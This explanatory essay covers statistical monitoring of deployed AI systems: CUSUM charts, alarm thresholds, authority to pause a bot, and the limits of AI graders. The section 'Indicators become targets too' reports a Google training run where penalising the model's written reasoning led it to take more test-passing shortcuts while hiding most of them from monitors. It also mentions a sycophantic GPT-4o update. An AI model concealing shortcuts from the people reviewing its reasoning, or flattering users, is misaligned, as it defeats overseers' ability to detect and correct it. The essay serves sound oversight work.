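Suppose monthly approval and correctness have a correlation of 0.8. In a month when both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the squared Mahalanobis distance, *D*², is 2.5. In a month when approval is 1.5 standard deviations above average and correctness is 1.5 below, *D*² is 22.5. Only the second month exceeds 9.2, a limit that would give a false alarm in about 1% of ordinary months if the measures are normally distributed.

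In Shukla's simulations of AI agents drifting from their goal, the full method raised an alarm after 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed limits on each measure. It also cut false alarms from 4.5% to 0.9%. Shukla planted the faults in these simulations, so the method may do worse on faults that nobody designed.

The method also adjusts its limits to recent results. That reduces false alarms, but a slow decline can lower the limits too, much as NASA's managers came to accept damage to the shuttle's seals. A fixed minimum for correctness would prevent this.

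### Cumulative-sum charts

A monthly audit makes the company wait for a complete sample and then starts again from nothing. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart updates a running score after every audited case and raises an alarm when the score reaches a limit. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe how hospitals can use one to monitor surgery. The score after case *i* is

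*X*ᵢ = max(0, *X*ᵢ₋₁ + *W*ᵢ)

where *W*ᵢ is ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) if the case failed and ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) if it succeeded. For Bot A, with *p*₀ at 5% and *p*₁ at 8%, each unsolved case adds 0.47 and each solved case subtracts 0.032. Starting from zero, one unsolved case lifts the score to 0.47, ten solved cases lower it to 0.15, and another unsolved case raises it to 0.62.

The score tends to fall toward zero when the unsolved share is 5% and to climb when it is 8%. Because the score can't go below zero, a long good period can't push it so low that it hides a later bad one.

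The company chooses the limit by weighing speed against false alarms. These averages for Bot A are approximate:

| Limit | Cases between false alarms | Months between false alarms, at 385 cases a month | Cases needed to detect a rise to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,800 | 7 | 270 |
| 4 | 8,400 | 22 | 390 |
| 5 | 24,000 | 62 | 510 |

With a limit of 4, the chart needs about as many cases to detect the rise as the monthly audit does. Its advantage is greater when the fault is severe. If the unsolved share jumped to 15%, the chart would raise the alarm after fewer than 100 cases on average, or about a week of auditing.

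The chart can also allow for differences between cases. Cordier and colleagues give each operation its own expected risk, so a complication in a very sick patient adds less to the score than one in a healthy patient. A company could likewise give billing disputes a higher expected failure rate than returns, because disputes go unsolved more often. Otherwise a month with many disputes could set off the alarm even though the bot had not changed.

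People without statistical training find CUSUM charts hard to read, so Cordier and colleagues combine theirs with a running count of failures above the expected number. After 385 cases with an 8% failure rate, that count would be about 12, which a manager can understand at once.

A company can track what users send as well as how their cases end. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) found, in two simulated clinical settings, that CUSUM was better suited to tracking gradual shifts in medical images than to judging individual images. CUSUM gave some false alarms, probably because the children in one set of X-rays varied widely in age. A shift in incoming cases can come before a rise in failures, but it does not show that anyone received worse service.

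### Who can stop the system

The company should set the alarm threshold and the response before launch, because managers who decide what an alarm means after it goes off can usually find a reason to wait. For Bot A, 27 or more unsolved cases out of 385 could trigger a second sample within a week, and 27 or more in that sample could trigger a return to the previous version. Abou Mrad and colleagues likewise recommend setting criteria in advance for reversing a clinical AI deployment, even if its scores from AI graders are improving. OpenAI, by contrast, promised to let behavior problems block a launch but did not publish a score at which they would.

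The person who owns the threshold should not earn a bonus for containment. At BP's Texas City refinery, the number of leaks rose for two years while most employees' bonuses depended far more on cutting costs. A manager with a containment bonus would have a similar reason to delay action by asking for another month of data. A bonus for low audit figures would be no better, because it would encourage the owner to choose lenient auditors. This one case doesn't prove that an independent owner would have acted, but it shows that an indicator achieves little when nobody has a reason to respond to it.

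The owner also needs a practical way to pause the system, and the authority to do so without first persuading the people who launched it. Staff handle 30,000 of the 100,000 contacts that Bot A receives each month, so switching the bot off would more than triple their work. The owner could instead restore the previous version, or send staff only the kind of case that is failing. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that the team should verify the fallback before release. OpenAI's fallback for its flattering GPT-4o update, for example, was an earlier version that was also too flattering.

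### What organizations have tried

T-Tech's A/B test used expert review, repeat contact and a preset limit on critical errors, which is good evidence that a company can combine these checks. But the test lasted only eight days, so it can't show whether T-Tech would catch a decline a year after launch.

Medicine has more experience with control charts. Cordier and colleagues built theirs from the records of 10,974 operations by 45 surgeons in Lyon. They did so after the operations, so their work shows that the method is feasible but not whether it makes patients safer. *Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections* (Anderson, Ilieş and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomized trial designed to test this by comparing infection rates under control charts with rates under traditional surveillance. A similar trial of AI monitoring would compare how many people were harmed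 with and without it.

Even so, hospitals have been slow to adopt control charts. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* summarizes a comparison of four types by Neuburger and colleagues, who found that CUSUM detected rises in harmful events quickly but noted that few clinical teams used control charts.

Monitoring of medical AI also seems to be patchy. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Some hospitals may monitor tools that lack such a plan. Abou Mrad and colleagues say the requirements they propose still need to be tested for feasibility and benefits.

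Schwartz and Waters propose that organizations share the cost of studying how AI works in practice. Their Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, is developing a "testing sandbox" in which panels of people do realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. Panelists report what they did, including when they gave up or switched tools. The same tasks are also run through scripted chatbot sessions, so researchers can compare ideal use with actual use.

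FRAME's "metrics hub" would turn test results into six types of indicators: who uses a system, how it fits into their tasks, how well it serves different groups, early signs of harm, value to the organization, and longer-term effects on society. Vendors would not control the figures. But a panelist with an invented refund problem loses nothing by giving up, and a company can't use a shared test to find out that a recent update broke its bot. FRAME would probably help more with choosing a system than with monitoring one.

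### Indicators become targets too

An early warning can fail the way a KPI can once someone optimizes for it. Google saw this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of shortcuts, such as passing a test without doing the task. In this run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

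Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Wording related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, while the number the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have seen an apparent improvement.

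In a comparable run where the scoring no longer covered the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty had suppressed them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

A company can keep the measure it uses as a warning separate from the measures it rewards. Once engineers use audited cases to repair a bot, those cases no longer provide an independent test. The company could show engineers half of each audit and keep the other half sealed, releasing only a count of its failures. If it still wants 385 sealed cases, it has to audit twice as many. The sealed count also loses some independence if the team uses it to choose between versions of the bot, so the company should also check results that are hard to fake, such as the money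 in a customer's account.

### AI graders can share the system's errors

Companies use AI to grade other AI systems because people can't read all the output. One vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that AI graders were good at detecting added or altered content in medical notes. But across eight designs, the graders did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. Ontario's auditors found that omissions are common in AI-drafted notes.

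Adding more model graders may not help. In an evaluation of a pediatric system, panels of different models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single model did, and the models agreed with one another more than with the physicians. When asked for a pass or fail, the models passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

An overall agreement rate can hide a grader's failure to catch unsafe notes. If clinicians judge 5 of 100 notes unsafe, a grader that passes every note still agrees with them on 95. A grader that catches all five unsafe notes but wrongly flags five safe ones has the same agreement rate.

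AI graders can still save labor if people check a random sample of the cases the graders pass. Suppose a grader reads all 70,000 of Bot A's closed cases and passes 67,000. If auditors check a random 300 of the passed cases and find 9 unsolved, the grader has probably missed about 2,000 unsolved cases, with a plausible range of 1,100 to 3,800.

The grader can change as well as the bot. In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose a CUSUM chart of how often clinicians and the grader disagree. If disagreement rises, the team can have the grader rescore a fixed set of old cases. Different verdicts would show that the grader has changed, while identical ones would point toward the bot or the mix of cases.

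### Cost and false alarms

At $50 an hour, the 64-hour audit of Bot A costs about $3,200. Closing 70,000 cases at Intercom's price of $0.99 each costs $69,300, so a monthly audit would add less than 5% to the bill. Audits of medical or legal advice would cost more because they need experts.

False alarms are a more serious objection. A monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the bot gets worse in 5 months out of 100, the test will give about 4 correct alarms and 5 false ones. Managers who find that most alarms are false may start to ignore them.

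Requiring a second sample would leave about 3 correct alarms and reduce false alarms to roughly one in 400 months. The company would miss some declines at first, but later audits could catch them if they persisted. It should also let easily collected indicators trigger an audit rather than a pause, because if eight unrelated indicators each had a 5% false alarm rate, at least one would go off in about a third of ordinary months.

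Small organizations face a harder choice, because having fewer cases hardly reduces the sample needed to detect a given change. A company that closes 1,000 cases a month would have to check more than a third of them to detect a rise from 5% to 8% within the month. It could settle for detecting only larger rises. With NIST's correction, checking about 54 cases, or nine hours of work, is enough to detect a rise from 5% to 15%.
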